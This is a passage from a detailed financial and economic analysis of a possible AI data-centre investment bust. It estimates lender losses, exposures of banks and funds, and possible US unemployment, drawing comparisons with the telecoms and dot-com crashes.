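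A good credit rating also gives investors less protection than they might expect. Thirteen of the companies that defaulted in 2002 had been investment-grade when they issued their bonds, and they accounted for 44 percent of the defaulted debt. Meta's rating is higher than WorldCom's was. But chip makers have taken on some of the same risks as Lucent. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus equals about a third of its annual sales at a recent quarter's pace, compared with 19 percent for all of Lucent's customer financing. Lucent lent to its customers directly, whereas Nvidia will owe money only if its partners fail to pay their bills.

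Chips age faster than fibre, which makes the AI boom riskier for lenders. A cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic ten years later. A buyer who gets a bankrupt AI campus cheaply in 2030 might have a good building and a valuable grid connection, but many of the chips might be outdated.

Fibre was not quite as durable an investment as it looks, however, because the price its owners could charge for each unit of capacity fell even though the glass lasted. Companies sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. Odlyzko pointed out that with traffic doubling every year, a customer would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years, so a 25-year contract was useful for only about three.

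The short life of chips could also help the industry recover sooner. Suppose computing capacity exceeds demand by 30 percent, a fifth of the chips go out of service each year and nobody buys new ones. The surplus would shrink to 4 percent after one year and become a shortage in the second, even if demand did not grow. Owners would probably keep some old chips longer because they are cheap to run. Lenders owed payments in the meantime could still lose heavily.

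The best argument against the telecoms comparison is that customers are using the AI capacity that exists today. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. This year's rise in rents for H100 chips supports their estimate. During the telecoms boom, by contrast, the price of transatlantic capacity was falling quickly even while executives talked of shortages.

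But the estimate covers only data centres that are already open. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 percent a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years. That implies yearly costs will almost quadruple. Without growth, revenue would cover only about 37 percent of those costs. Some of today's revenue also comes from developers, such as OpenAI, that are spending their investors' money.

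AI companies could also repeat the carriers' mistake of treating a short burst of growth as a permanent rate. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Another year of such growth would take it from $68 billion to more than $800 billion a year. The current plans don't require growth that fast, but Odlyzko's traffic figures show that an industry can end up with far too much capacity even when demand doubles every year.

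### What usually falls first

In both the British railway and telecoms crashes, share prices fell before construction did. Railway building peaked about two years after railway shares did. Telecoms and internet shares peaked in early 2000, and Nortel's customers were sharply cutting orders by the second quarter of 2001. Global Crossing went bankrupt nearly two years after the peak in share prices, and WorldCom more than two years after.

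How long construction continues after share prices fall probably depends on how builders get their money. The railways could demand more money from existing shareholders, so they kept building for longer. Many telecoms carriers needed new loans and had to stop soon after investors refused. Today's hyperscalers have their own cash and long contracts, which should keep construction going for some time after share prices fall. Neoclouds and developers that need to raise money every few months might have to stop much sooner.

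Defaults are a less reliable guide to timing. The default rate on American high-yield bonds began to rise in 1999, about two years before the recession of 2001, and was still rising after the recession had ended. An investor who expected an immediate crash at the first increase would have been early, and the largest bankruptcies came much too late to serve as a warning.

The shares of data-centre suppliers have fallen since June 2026, while the largest companies plan to spend more in 2027. This pattern matches the early stages of the crashes of the 1840s and 2000s, but it also matches the British railway boom of the 1830s, when share prices collapsed, construction continued and patient investors made money. The outcome in each case depended on whether enough paying customers arrived, which investors could not tell from share prices in advance.

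## Who would bear the losses, and could they cause a financial crisis?

Shareholders would lose the most in an AI crash, and investors in private-credit funds would bear the first losses on unpaid loans. Banks have also lent heavily to the industry, but other investors usually take losses before banks do. A repeat of the 2008 banking crisis therefore looks unlikely with today's debt. Central banks worry more about frightened investors selling many kinds of assets at once, and about how quickly the debt is still growing.

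### How building less could lead to defaults

A crisis could start while every large company is still paying its bills. Suppose a hyperscaler decides it needs less computing power than planned. It keeps paying rent on its existing data centres, but lets some leases run out and signs few new ones.

One of the hyperscaler's landlords has to refinance a loan that year. The landlord's data centre earns $100 million a year, and buyers of such buildings want a return of 6 percent, so the building is worth 100 ÷ 0.06, or about $1.67 billion. The landlord owes 75 percent of that, or $1.25 billion. Once the hyperscaler plans to leave, buyers expect the next tenant to pay only $80 million a year, and they want a return of 7 percent because the income is less certain. The value falls to 80 ÷ 0.07, or about $1.14 billion. A new lender that also lends 75 percent of the value will provide only $857 million,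 so the landlord has to find another $393 million or default.

A downturn would affect other loans at different speeds, as Hepp explains for Chicago Booth. If a borrower has pledged shares, the lender can demand more collateral soon after the share price falls. If the collateral is chips, the lender can lower its estimate of their value and lend less. A project loan may cause no trouble until the tenant's finances weaken, the borrower breaks a condition of the loan or the loan comes due.

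Defaults would then trigger guarantees such as Broadcom's promise to cover losses on Anthropic's chips. Investors would want a higher return on Broadcom's debt and on any other debt that relied on its promises.

Wider credit spreads hurt lenders even if every borrower pays. If the $1.1 trillion of public debt that the Fed counts fell in price by 7 percent, its holders would lose about $77 billion on paper. An insurer that keeps its bonds until the borrowers repay them would recover its loss, but a fund whose investors want to leave might have to sell at the lower price.

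Investors who can't sell private loans may sell other assets instead. Business development companies (BDCs) are American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms, and many let investors withdraw only a limited amount each quarter. The Fed found that BDCs were still capping withdrawals this autumn and that more money was leaving them than coming in. Investors stuck in these funds could raise cash by selling shares or government bonds, which would spread the losses to markets unrelated to data centres. Hedge funds could add to the selling because they have borrowed more than at any time since the Fed's records began in 2013.

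Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), describes how this process could reinforce itself. A customer's long-term promise to pay raises the value of a company or project, which can then borrow more to pay for more construction. If investors begin to doubt the promises, values fall, borrowers can raise less money and refinancing becomes harder.

### Up to $140 billion of credit losses

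Hepp ran a stress test, which estimates losses under deliberately harsh assumptions. He sorted about $1.07 trillion of AI infrastructure debt by type, then traced which customers' payments each type relies on and which investors would lose money first. In his scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value, and lenders permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion.

Hepp calls the fall in shares "an illustrative stress calibration". It is not a forecast, and he does not estimate how overvalued the shares are or how likely a crash is. The scenario is useful mainly for comparing the two losses, because it shows lenders losing about a cent or less for every dollar that shareholders lose.

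Lenders do better because a company can lose half its market value and still pay its rent and interest. Hyperscaler bonds make up almost half of the debt in Hepp's count, and they would probably fall in price without defaulting. If none defaulted, lenders would lose between 11 and 26 percent of the other $545 billion. Hepp's article doesn't give loss rates by type of debt, but the invented rates below would produce the top of his range.

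| Debt | Amount | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | $520 billion | 0 percent | $0 |
| Loans to data centres and other projects | $250 billion | 20 percent | $50 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion | 30 percent | $60 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | 20 percent | $12 billion |
| Loans against GPUs and other assets | $35 billion | 50 percent | $17.5 billion |
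| Total | $1,065 billion | 13 percent | $139.5 billion |

Lenders could lose more than this. In 2002, 40 percent of European high-yield debt defaulted, and creditors of failed American communications companies recovered about 17 percent of what they were owed. At those rates, lenders would lose about $180 billion of the $545 billion. But many AI lenders have claims on buildings, power connections and signed leases, so they should recover more than WorldCom's bondholders did.

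A loss of $140 billion would be about 0.5 percent of US GDP. Investors lost about $42 billion on American communications bonds in 2002, or about 0.4 percent of GDP at the time, and the high-yield market absorbed the loss without a panic. On Hepp's figures, unpaid AI loans would hurt their owners but would not be enough to cause a financial crisis without further borrowing or a much wider sell-off.

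### Who loses first

In Hepp's test, private-credit funds and specialised AI infrastructure funds would take most of the first losses and pass them on to their investors, mainly pension plans and endowments. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money, as would private investors in BDCs, though to a smaller extent. Such insurers in America had investments of more than $700 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications*, a study for the ECB by Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026).

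Banks that lend to private-credit funds are safer than the funds' investors because banks usually get paid first. Suppose a fund lends $100, of which $30 came from a bank and $70 from the fund's own investors. If the fund loses $20 on its loans, its investors lose 29 percent of their money and the bank loses nothing. The bank loses money only if the fund loses more than $70. The example is realistic, since Cera and colleagues report that American private-credit funds have average leverage of around 30 percent. But they warn that the companies that borrow from the funds and the investors who own them may also have debts.

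An investor can also be less diversified than it thinks. Hepp describes an institution that owns hyperscaler shares, a data-centre fund, a private-credit fund that lends to computing companies, and securities from an insurer that invests in infrastructure. The institution classifies these holdings separately, but they all depend on demand for AI computing.

Suppose a $100 billion pension plan holds $15 billion of AI shares, $3 billion in a data-centre fund and $2 billion of AI-related private credit. If these fall by 40, 30 and 20 percent respectively, the plan loses $7.3 billion, including $6 billion on the shares. A plan like this would lose far more from a fall in the stock market than from defaults, even though it owns some of the riskiest debt.

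### The ECB's test of insurers, pension funds and banks

Cera and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe. Their exercise, published in May 2026, tested how euro area institutions would cope with trouble in private credit around the world. It added the losses in three stages:

1. Many private-credit borrowers default. Among software companies, 30 percent of the debt defaults and lenders lose 80 percent of it. Among other borrowers, 10 percent defaults and lenders lose half.
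2. Software companies also default on high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, which are loans that banks arrange for companies with a lot of debt and then sell to investors. The loss rates are the same as in private credit.
3. Other investors take fright. Share prices fall by 30 percent, and high-yield bonds lose 25 percent of their value as investors withdraw from funds.

| Euro area institutions | Private-credit exposure | Share of total assets | Result of the test |
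|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | €211 billion | 2.3 percent | Largest losses in euros |
| Pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4 percent | Largest losses relative to assets |
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2 percent | Losses of no more than 1.3 percent of equity |

The third stage causes by far the largest losses. In the first stage, a lender loses 24 percent of its software loans and 5 percent of its other loans. Even if insurers had lent all their €211 billion to software companies, they would lose only about €51 billion, or 0.6 percent of their assets. Insurers and pension funds lose much more when shares fall, because they own so many shares.

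Banks could easily absorb their losses in the test, which reach at most about €33 billion against equity of about €2.5 trillion. Insurers and pension funds would have a harder time, but they can usually wait for prices to recover because their customers can't all demand their money at once. Policyholders would bear some of the insurers' losses directly, since many policies pay out according to the value of the investments.

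The test does not show what would happen if data centres failed. Its shock to software companies reflects a fear that AI will work so well that customers stop buying software. In an AI crash, some of those companies might do better. The test also assumes that investment-grade bonds keep their value, although Hepp expects wider spreads on strong companies' debt to be among the first effects of a sell-off. Insurers and pension funds that own many hyperscaler bonds could therefore lose more than the test suggests.

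Another weakness of the estimate for banks is that it counts only money that funds had already borrowed. Funds short of cash in a crisis could also draw on credit lines that banks had promised, which would increase the banks' exposure just as the loans became riskier. Cera and colleagues took the estimate, which covers 12 euro area banks in 2024, from supervisory data in a May 2026 report on private credit by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. They also note that the FSB's earlier recommendations on fund withdrawals and borrowing did not focus on private-credit funds, and suggest checking whether those recommendations apply to such funds.

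By November, the ECB was paying more attention to AI debt itself. Technology companies have been selling bonds in euros to help fund data centres, which gives European investors a direct stake in the boom, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB still judged that banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI assets, but warned that losses could reach them through their links with funds and insurers. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) adds that safeguards against system-wide risks are less developed for these firms than for banks.

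The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also saw two possible causes of a fall. Competition from cheaper models or worries about financing could make investors lose faith in AI companies' expected profits. Falling model prices could therefore lead to a sell-off before any developer missed a payment.

### What the largest US banks have at stake

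American banks have more at stake. The Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in the boom. Lichtenberg lists these as large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related special purpose vehicles, private-credit vehicles and utilities.

Exposure is the amount a bank has at risk with a borrower, not the amount it expects to lose. A simple formula connects the two:

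expected loss = exposure × chance of default × share lost after a default

If 1 percent of the $1 trillion defaulted in a normal year and banks lost 40 percent of the defaulted amount, they would lose $4 billion. If 10 percent defaulted, they would lose $40 billion at the same loss rate. They could lose the full $1 trillion only if every borrower defaulted and the banks recovered nothing.

The total also combines very different risks. A loan to Microsoft is much safer than a loan to a developer with one unfinished building. A utility that connects data centres to the grid can also collect money from homes and factories, and a private-credit fund may lend mostly to businesses unrelated to AI. Adding the $1 trillion to Hepp's total could count some bank loans to data-centre projects twice.

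EconoTimes reports that the Fed considers the banking system sound and resilient, and includes these exposures in its annual stress test of large banks. 樊 adds that the banks' capital is near a historical high. But they also have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose further. A bank could therefore face losses from AI and from higher interest rates at the same time.

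The Fed's list of exposures omits hedge funds and the many ordinary businesses that would lose sales in a recession. Banks lend to both, so an AI crash could hurt banks through customers who never borrowed to build a data centre. The size of those losses would depend on how far the economy shrank.

### Why hidden risks can make a sell-off worse

If investors can't tell who bears the risk, which is Barr's concern, a small amount of bad debt could cause a large fall in prices. Suppose ten companies each have a bond worth $100, and one is about to default and repay only $20. If investors know which one, its bond falls to $20 and the others stay at $100, for a total loss of $80.

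If investors can't tell the companies apart, each bond is worth $92 on average. Cautious investors may pay only $85, because they don't know whether the seller has better information. The ten bonds then lose $150 in total, almost twice the $80 they would lose at $92 each, and the nine sound companies have to pay more interest when they refinance. If one of them can't afford to, it becomes a bad borrower because of investors' uncertainty.

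Barr has evidence that the risks are becoming harder to trace. The companies' obligations outside their balance sheets have grown faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Michelle Bowman, another senior Fed official, warned in November that complex AI financing makes it harder to judge whether the other party to a deal can pay, as reported in EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

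AI could also make a sell-off worse. Barr warned that traders who rely on AI models might all act alike, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). If many of these traders sold the same shares after bad news about data centres, prices could fall further than the news justified. This is only a possibility, and the same thing happened without AI this summer, when investors sold out of crowded trades in chip makers.

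Secrecy in private lending can slow a crisis as well as worsen it. Because private loans rarely trade, Hepp expects funds to recognise many of the losses gradually, through delayed projects, renegotiated loans and lower valuations. Most of these lenders don't depend on short-term funding, so they have time to negotiate with a struggling borrower instead of selling its debt immediately.

But when a fund is slow to recognize losses, its investors have a reason to leave early. Suppose a fund values its loans at $100 when they are worth $90. If investors with a fifth of the shares withdraw at the stated value, they take $20. The remaining investors have shares with a stated value of $80 but assets worth only $70, so each stated dollar is worth 87.5 cents instead of 90. Limits on withdrawals slow this process, but when one fund imposes them, it can make investors in other funds nervous.

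### How different is this from 2008?

Private credit is a smaller part of the economy than risky mortgages were before the 2008 crisis. Cera and colleagues put the American private-credit market at $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7 percent of GDP. The market for subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, was $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9 percent of GDP. Private-credit funds also borrow less than the investors in subprime mortgages did, and most of their money comes from investors who can't withdraw it quickly.

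Banks have more capital now than in 2008. They also owned many of the bad mortgages themselves then, whereas most of their loans to private-credit funds are repaid before other investors receive anything.

This year's markets also offer some reassurance. Data-centre suppliers lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, but no wave of defaults followed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that weaknesses in the financial system had made some price falls worse, but that there had been little spillover between markets. For example, hedge funds seem to have helped push up French government bond yields by reducing their borrowing, with limited effects elsewhere.

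These tests were milder than Hepp's scenario, in which AI shares lose at least twice as much. Many of the suppliers whose shares fell also had little debt. The Bank of England warned that AI financing is linking parts of the financial system more closely, making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. It also worried that trouble in AI, government debt and private credit could come at the same time.

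Governments might also find it harder to help than they did in 2008. The Bank of England says rising public debt is making governments less able to respond to shocks. Central banks have been raising interest rates to control inflation, and if inflation stayed high during a crash, they would have to choose between supporting markets and keeping prices stable.

The case against a repeat of the 2008 crisis is strong for banks but weaker for the financial system as a whole. Funds, insurers and pension plans can bear large losses without failing, but they can react by selling assets and stopping lending, which can make it hard for sound companies to refinance. Nobody has publicly tested how they would respond if AI shares, hyperscaler bonds and data-centre loans all lost value together.

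### How quickly the estimates age

Official views have become more cautious as the borrowing has grown. In November 2025, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that AI firms had real earnings and carried little debt, according to Yardeni's (2026) table of Fed speeches. In January 2026, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* said the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". Both judgements were reasonable at the time, but more than half of today's public AI debt has probably been issued since then.

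The ECB's test is newer, but it used private-credit exposures from 2024 and 2025, before most of this year's borrowing. Cera and colleagues cite market estimates that private credit could supply up to 30 percent, or $900 billion, of the $3 trillion that data centres are expected to need over the next few years. Adding the full $900 billion to the American total for 2024 would bring private credit to $2.3 trillion, or about 7.7 percent of that year's GDP. This is much closer to the size of the subprime market in 2006, though the economy will have grown by the time lenders provide the money, and some of it may come from outside the United States.

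Hepp's estimate is more recent because it includes borrowing from the first half of 2026, but it will also need updating. If the $545 billion of debt outside hyperscaler bonds doubled and the loss rates stayed the same, his estimated losses would rise to between $120 billion and $280 billion. He found that suppliers' loans and guarantees "cannot be measured reliably". A guarantee moves a loss from a lender to a supplier, so including guarantees would change how losses are divided more than it would change the total.

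The loss rates might rise too. Lenders usually finance the safest projects first, and private-credit funds still had about €508 billion to invest worldwide in late 2025, compared with €1.1 trillion already invested (figures from Cera and colleagues). The uninvested money could help existing borrowers refinance in a downturn, but it could also lead fund managers to accept weaker borrowers while the boom lasts.

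Two central banks are working on better estimates. According to Lichtenberg, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said in November that Fed staff had begun to model several futures for AI, including a growth boom and a disappointment. The Bank of England is testing how private markets would behave under stress and, according to EconoTimes, plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.

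## How deep a recession could follow, and how many jobs would it cost?

A crash like the one in Hepp's stress test could leave about 1.3 million more Americans unemployed. That estimate depends on a few simple assumptions, and harsher ones raise it to about 4 million. The lower figure would mean a sharp slowdown or a mild recession, with a smaller rise in unemployment than after the dot-com crash. Falling share prices would probably eliminate more American jobs than cancelled data centres would, because much of the equipment in a data centre is imported.

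### Three routes to unemployment

Job losses would come soonest from cancelled orders. Private companies were spending about $59 billion a year on data-centre construction in May 2026, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a research note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). If $250,000 of building work supports one construction job for a year, roughly the industry average, that spending supports about 240,000 jobs. Makers of cooling systems and electrical equipment would also lose work.

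Falling share prices would reduce sales at shops, restaurants and car dealers. Someone whose retirement fund shrinks by $100,000 may put off buying a car even though their salary hasn't changed. Economists call this the wealth effect.

Tighter credit would hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. A fund that has lost money on data centres has less to lend, so a furniture maker that needs to refinance may have to pay more interest or cancel a new factory. Hepp's estimate of credit losses is small compared with the economy, so tighter credit would do serious damage only if frightened lenders cut lending by much more than they had lost.

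All three would cause further losses, because people who lose their jobs spend less at other businesses.

### How much growth does AI investment supply?

Estimates run from nearly all of US growth to none of it, mainly because some economists subtract imported equipment and others don't. GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

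If Amazon buys $100 of servers and $80 of that pays for imports, investment rises by $100 and imports by $80, so GDP rises by only $20. If companies cut this spending, American output would fall by much less than American investment, because many of the lost orders would have gone to factories in Asia.

The table adds up the quarterly estimates in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The figures are percentage points of annualized GDP growth.

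| Quarter | AI-related investment | Net trade in computers and parts | Contribution after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025, second | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025, third | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025, fourth | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026, first | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that AI investment supplied essentially all growth is about the fourth quarter of 2025, when the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 percent, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The economy seems to have shrunk if you subtract the full 0.75 points of AI investment, but it still grew slightly if you subtract only the 0.14 points that remain after accounting for trade. Those 0.14 points are about 70 percent of the quarter's growth only because growth was so low. If the economy had grown at 2 percent, they would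 have been 7 percent.

The same problem affects a widely repeated figure for the first half of 2025. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in that period to investment in information-processing equipment and software. The Richmond Fed repeated the figure as the share due to "AI investments", although the category also includes ordinary office computers. After government revisions, growth in the two quarters now averages about 2 percent. The investments on Soto and colleagues' narrower list added an average of about 1 percentage point before accounting for trade, or half of that growth.

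Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Soto and colleagues' figures for the year average about 0.5 percentage points after accounting for trade. They include all business software, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and without software the average would be about 0.2 points. The figures also leave out networking equipment and count some power projects that serve other industries, so the true contribution could be somewhat higher or lower.

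The latest data are closer to Hatzius's view. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 percent, with investment in information-processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But imports of computers and chips rose so much that they roughly cancelled out the investment in computers and software, according to *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. An earlier post there, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), attributes most of the change from the previous quarter to companies adding to their stocks of unsold goods.

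AI investment therefore seems to have added up to half a percentage point to GDP growth in 2025 and almost nothing in the latest quarter. GDP growth depends on the change in investment, so if companies spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, AI investment would add nothing to growth. If they spent less, it would reduce growth.

Some of the workers and materials would also go to other projects. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. A builder who loses a data-centre contract might get work on a hospital or a block of flats. The switch would take time, and an unemployed electrician in rural Louisiana might have to move.

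### The boost from share prices

Rising share prices may have helped the economy more than construction has. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of 2025's 2 percent growth in consumption to rising wealth. American households' wealth grew 5 percent that year after inflation. By the blog's estimates, if wealth stopped growing, consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point, and a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 share index between June and December 2026 would be enough to stop wealth growing.

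This boost of two-thirds of a point is larger than Soto and colleagues' figure for AI investment in 2025. But wealth also includes houses and shares in companies unrelated to AI, so only part of the boost comes from the AI boom.

The same research gives a rough check on how much people spend out of each dollar of wealth. Households were worth about $170 trillion at the start of 2025, so a 5 percent rise added about $8.5 trillion. One percent of consumption was about $200 billion, so people spent a little over two cents more for each extra dollar of wealth. The figure after a crash could differ, because it depends on who owns the shares. A billionaire who loses $1 million probably won't change their spending, whereas a retired couple who lose half their savings may have to cut back.

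This year's fall in AI shares has not yet visibly reduced consumer spending, which grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter, by the first estimate. This is weak evidence against the wealth effect. At three cents per dollar lost, the $4.2 trillion loss on data-centre suppliers would reduce spending by only $126 billion, probably over a year or more. The loss also erased less than half of the previous year's gains, and some of the heaviest falls came in November, after the quarter had ended.

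### A worked example

The number of people who would become unemployed is roughly

U = L × k × [D × (1 − m) + c × W / Y]

Here D is the fall in AI investment as a share of GDP, and m is the share of that investment that comes from abroad. W is the wealth households lose, c is how much they cut spending for each dollar lost, and Y is GDP. The number k is the rise in the unemployment rate, in percentage points, for each 1 percent of lost output. L is the number of people working or looking for work, about 170 million.

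Suppose AI investment falls by 1 percent of GDP, and half of the equipment and services would have come from abroad. American output would then fall by 0.5 percent. Suppose also that households lose $10 trillion in wealth and spend three cents less for each dollar lost. Their spending would fall by $300 billion, which is 1 percent of the $30 trillion economy reported by Axios (2026). The total loss would be 1.5 percent of output. If unemployment rises by half a percentage point for each 1 percent of output lost, it would rise by 0.75 points, or about 1.3 million people.

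These assumptions are reasonable, but none of them is certain:

- **The fall in investment.** Spending on data-centre construction and computers rose from about $179 billion a year at the end of 2023 to $442 billion in early 2026, by the Fed economists' data. A fall of 1 percent of GDP, or $300 billion, would undo all of that increase. Spending has grown since then, so a larger fall is possible.
- **The imported share.** From the start of 2025 to early 2026, trade in computers offset about 36 percent of AI-related investment. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips offset nearly all of the investment in computers and software. Half is a compromise between the two. If companies cancelled buildings before chips, the imported share would be lower and more of the lost jobs would be American.
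- **The lost wealth.** Hepp's scenario has AI shares losing $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Foreigners own some of those shares, so American households would lose less than the total unless other shares fell too.
- **The cut in spending.** Three cents is slightly more than the two-cent estimate from 2025. A larger figure would make sense if people reacted more strongly to losses than to gains.
- **The rise in unemployment.** The link between output and unemployment is known as Okun's law, after the economist Arthur Okun. It works only roughly, because some employers keep workers they don't currently need while others cut jobs early.

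The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lost output | Rise in unemployment rate | More people unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 percent | 0.75 points | 1.3 million |
| Investment falls by 2 percent of GDP | 2.0 percent | 1.0 point | 1.7 million |
| 80 percent comes from abroad | 1.2 percent | 0.6 points | 1.0 million |
| Households lose $5 trillion | 1.0 percent | 0.5 points | 0.9 million |
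| Households lose $14 trillion | 1.9 percent | 0.95 points | 1.6 million |
| They spend two cents less per dollar | 1.2 percent | 0.6 points | 1.0 million |
| They spend five cents less per dollar | 2.2 percent | 1.1 points | 1.8 million |
| Unemployment rises 0.7 points per 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 1.05 points | 1.8 million |
| Tighter credit cuts other spending by 0.5 percent of GDP | 2.0 percent | 1.0 point | 1.7 million |
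| Each lost dollar of output costs another 50 cents | 2.3 percent | 1.1 points | 1.9 million |

No single change takes the total above 2 million, but several could happen together. If investment fell by 2 percent of GDP, households lost $14 trillion and cut spending by five cents for each dollar lost, and unemployment rose by 0.7 points for each 1 percent of lost output, about 4 million more people would be unemployed. Adding the credit squeeze and the further loss of 50 cents per dollar would bring the total to almost 7 million.

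In a milder case, 80 percent of the cancelled investment would have come from abroad. Households would lose $5 trillion and cut their spending by two cents for each dollar lost, and unemployment would rise by 0.3 percentage points for each 1 percent of lost output. About 270,000 more people would then be unemployed, an increase that economists might struggle to distinguish from ordinary changes in the job market.

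Job losses could be higher than the rise in unemployment, because official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work. Someone who retires early or goes back to college after a layoff isn't counted.

A loss of 1.5 percent of output might not cause a recession, depending on how quickly it happened. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports an estimate of 2.9 percent annualized growth in the fourth quarter. If the loss were spread over a full year, growth at that rate would slow to about 1.4 percent. If it happened within six months and the economy would otherwise have grown at 2 percent a year, output would shrink by about 0.5 percent over those six months, which would probably count as a mild recession.

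### What central banks have published

The BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* compares the current boom with earlier investment booms, including those in Japanese commercial property and Australian mining. In the year after those booms ended, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower than during them. By the half-point rule, a one-point drop in growth would raise American unemployment by about 850,000 people, somewhat fewer than in the worked example.

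The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy. The BIS economists warn that the damage from the end of the AI boom could also exceed the average if share prices fell sharply or hidden borrowing caused trouble in credit markets. Their sample contains only six earlier booms, and they can't separate the effect of lower investment from the effects of other problems at the time. AI investment has also grown considerably since the bulletin appeared.

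Fed Chair Kevin Warsh described a similar danger in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In one of his three scenarios, AI disappoints investors after years of heavy spending and rising share prices. Expected returns and share prices then fall, "leading to an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment" (quoted in Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). He said the economy would eventually recover, "but without the productivity gains".

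The other scenarios are a boom with nearly full employment, and fast growth in which automation raises unemployment. Warsh called the scenarios "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that Fed staff could draw up many others, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). The speech shows that the Fed takes an AI-led slowdown seriously, but Warsh gave no figures or probabilities for any of the scenarios.

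### Unemployment after 2001 and 2008

American unemployment rose from 4.3 percent in March 2001, when the recession began, to 6.3 percent in June 2003. After the housing crash, it rose from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. With today's workforce, the same increases would mean the following:

| Downturn | Rise in unemployment rate | Equivalent number of people today |
|---|---|---|
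| Worked example | 0.75 points | 1.3 million |
| After 2001 | 2 points | 3.4 million |
| Worked example with harsher assumptions | 2.3 points | 4.0 million |
| After 2007 | 5 points | 8.5 million |

The dot-com crash, which also began with technology shares, is a useful check on the worked example. The Nasdaq's loss of $4.4 trillion equalled about 43 percent of US GDP in 2000. The same share of today's economy would be about $13 trillion, which is within Hepp's range. Yet unemployment rose almost three times as much after the dot-com crash as in the worked example. The BIS economists note that, relative to GDP, technology investment rose twice as much before 2000 as AI investment had risen by mid-2025, so there was more to cut. The September 2001 attacks and several accounting scandals also hurt the economy.

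Both downturns suggest that the half-point rule may be too optimistic. The economy grew by 1.0 percent in 2001 and 1.7 percent in 2002. If it could have grown by 3 percent a year, output ended up about 3.3 percent lower than it could have been, and unemployment rose by about 0.6 points for each 1 percent of output lost. The same calculation for 2008 and 2009, assuming potential growth of 2.5 percent a year, gives about 0.7 points. At these rates, the number of unemployed people in the worked example would rise by about 1.5 million to 1.8 million.

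The job losses also lasted longer than the recessions. The 2001 recession ended that November, but unemployment kept rising for another 19 months. If a crash began in 2027, workers could still be losing their jobs in 2028 or 2029.

### Could the Fed soften the blow?

The Fed normally fights a recession by cutting interest rates. Lower rates make it cheaper to buy a house, expand a business or refinance a debt, and they tend to raise share prices. The Fed cut its main rate by 4.75 percentage points during 2001 and by about 5 points from September 2007 to December 2008. On 28 October 2026 it held the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, so it could cut by a little less than 4 points before reaching zero.

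The Fed may be reluctant to use that room because of inflation, which had been above its 2 percent goal for close to six years, according to Warsh (2026) in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*. Third-quarter inflation looked close to the goal, at 2.1 percent, or 2.5 percent without food and energy, according to the official GDP release. But inflation rose again in October, and many members of the Fed's rate-setting committee then supported further rate increases, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. 樊 reports that by mid-November investors considered a December increase almost certain and expected at least three increases by the end of 2027.

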